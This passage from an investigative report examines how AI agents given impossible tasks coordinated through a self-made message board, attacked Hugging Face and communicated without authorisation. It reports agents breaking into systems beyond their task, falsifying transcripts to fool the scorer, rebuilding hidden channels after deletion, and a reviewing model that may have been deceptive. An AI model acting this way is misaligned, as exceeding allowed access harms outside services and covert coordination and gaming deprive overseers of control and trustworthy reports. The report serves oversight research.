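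The agents also responded to problems that their own cooperation had created. After one accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose. But one acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so agents may have trusted signed messages more than was justified. Mistaken lessons also spread. One agent noticed that waves of computer restarts had come at similar intervals, predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry, but the wave did not come at the predicted time.

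### How far to trust the reconstruction

The message board clearly let agents pool their work and pass on discoveries, but nobody can say how many attacks it added, because no comparison group had the same impossible tasks without a board. Some agents might have attacked Hugging Face on their own, since OpenAI found cases during training where single agents broke technical limits to finish a task.

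Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have been deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that agents had made while testing ways to fool the scorer. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the labels for motives, which the investigators had little time to check.

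OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They state that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

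### Changes that outlasted a single task

Most of this evidence concerns agents that influenced each other while working on their tasks. The board also served as a shared memory, so a lesson could reach other agents after the one that wrote it had stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed much of the group's work. A later wave of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages.

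An earlier deletion suggests that something besides this memory lasted. Agents had used a similar board since May, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July while repairing the service. New agents started on 7 July and were exchanging messages within about 20 hours. They built a new board without access to the old messages, whereas in Cahyono's experiments, deleting all memory ended collusion between pairs of agents.

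OpenAI attributes this partly to training. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to settings where the tool was unavailable. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note in a shared system and others realised they could use the system to communicate. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

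This is the best evidence in either case that contact between agents led to a change in a model's weights. It comes only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators' agreement did not cover training. The model was also learning many other things during the run, and a more capable model might find hidden channels more often even if it had never been rewarded for communicating. Capable agents with impossible tasks and a shared service might also have rebuilt the board without having learned a habit of communicating in training. Researchers could test the effect of contact by giving the same tasks to a second model, trained in the same way except that it could not reach other agents during training.

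Instructions still strongly affected the agents' behavior, whatever they had learned in training. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software from its coding product, Codex. In preliminary tests, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level under the simpler instructions used for research models. The tests did not measure whether the agents would still have looked for ways to contact each other.
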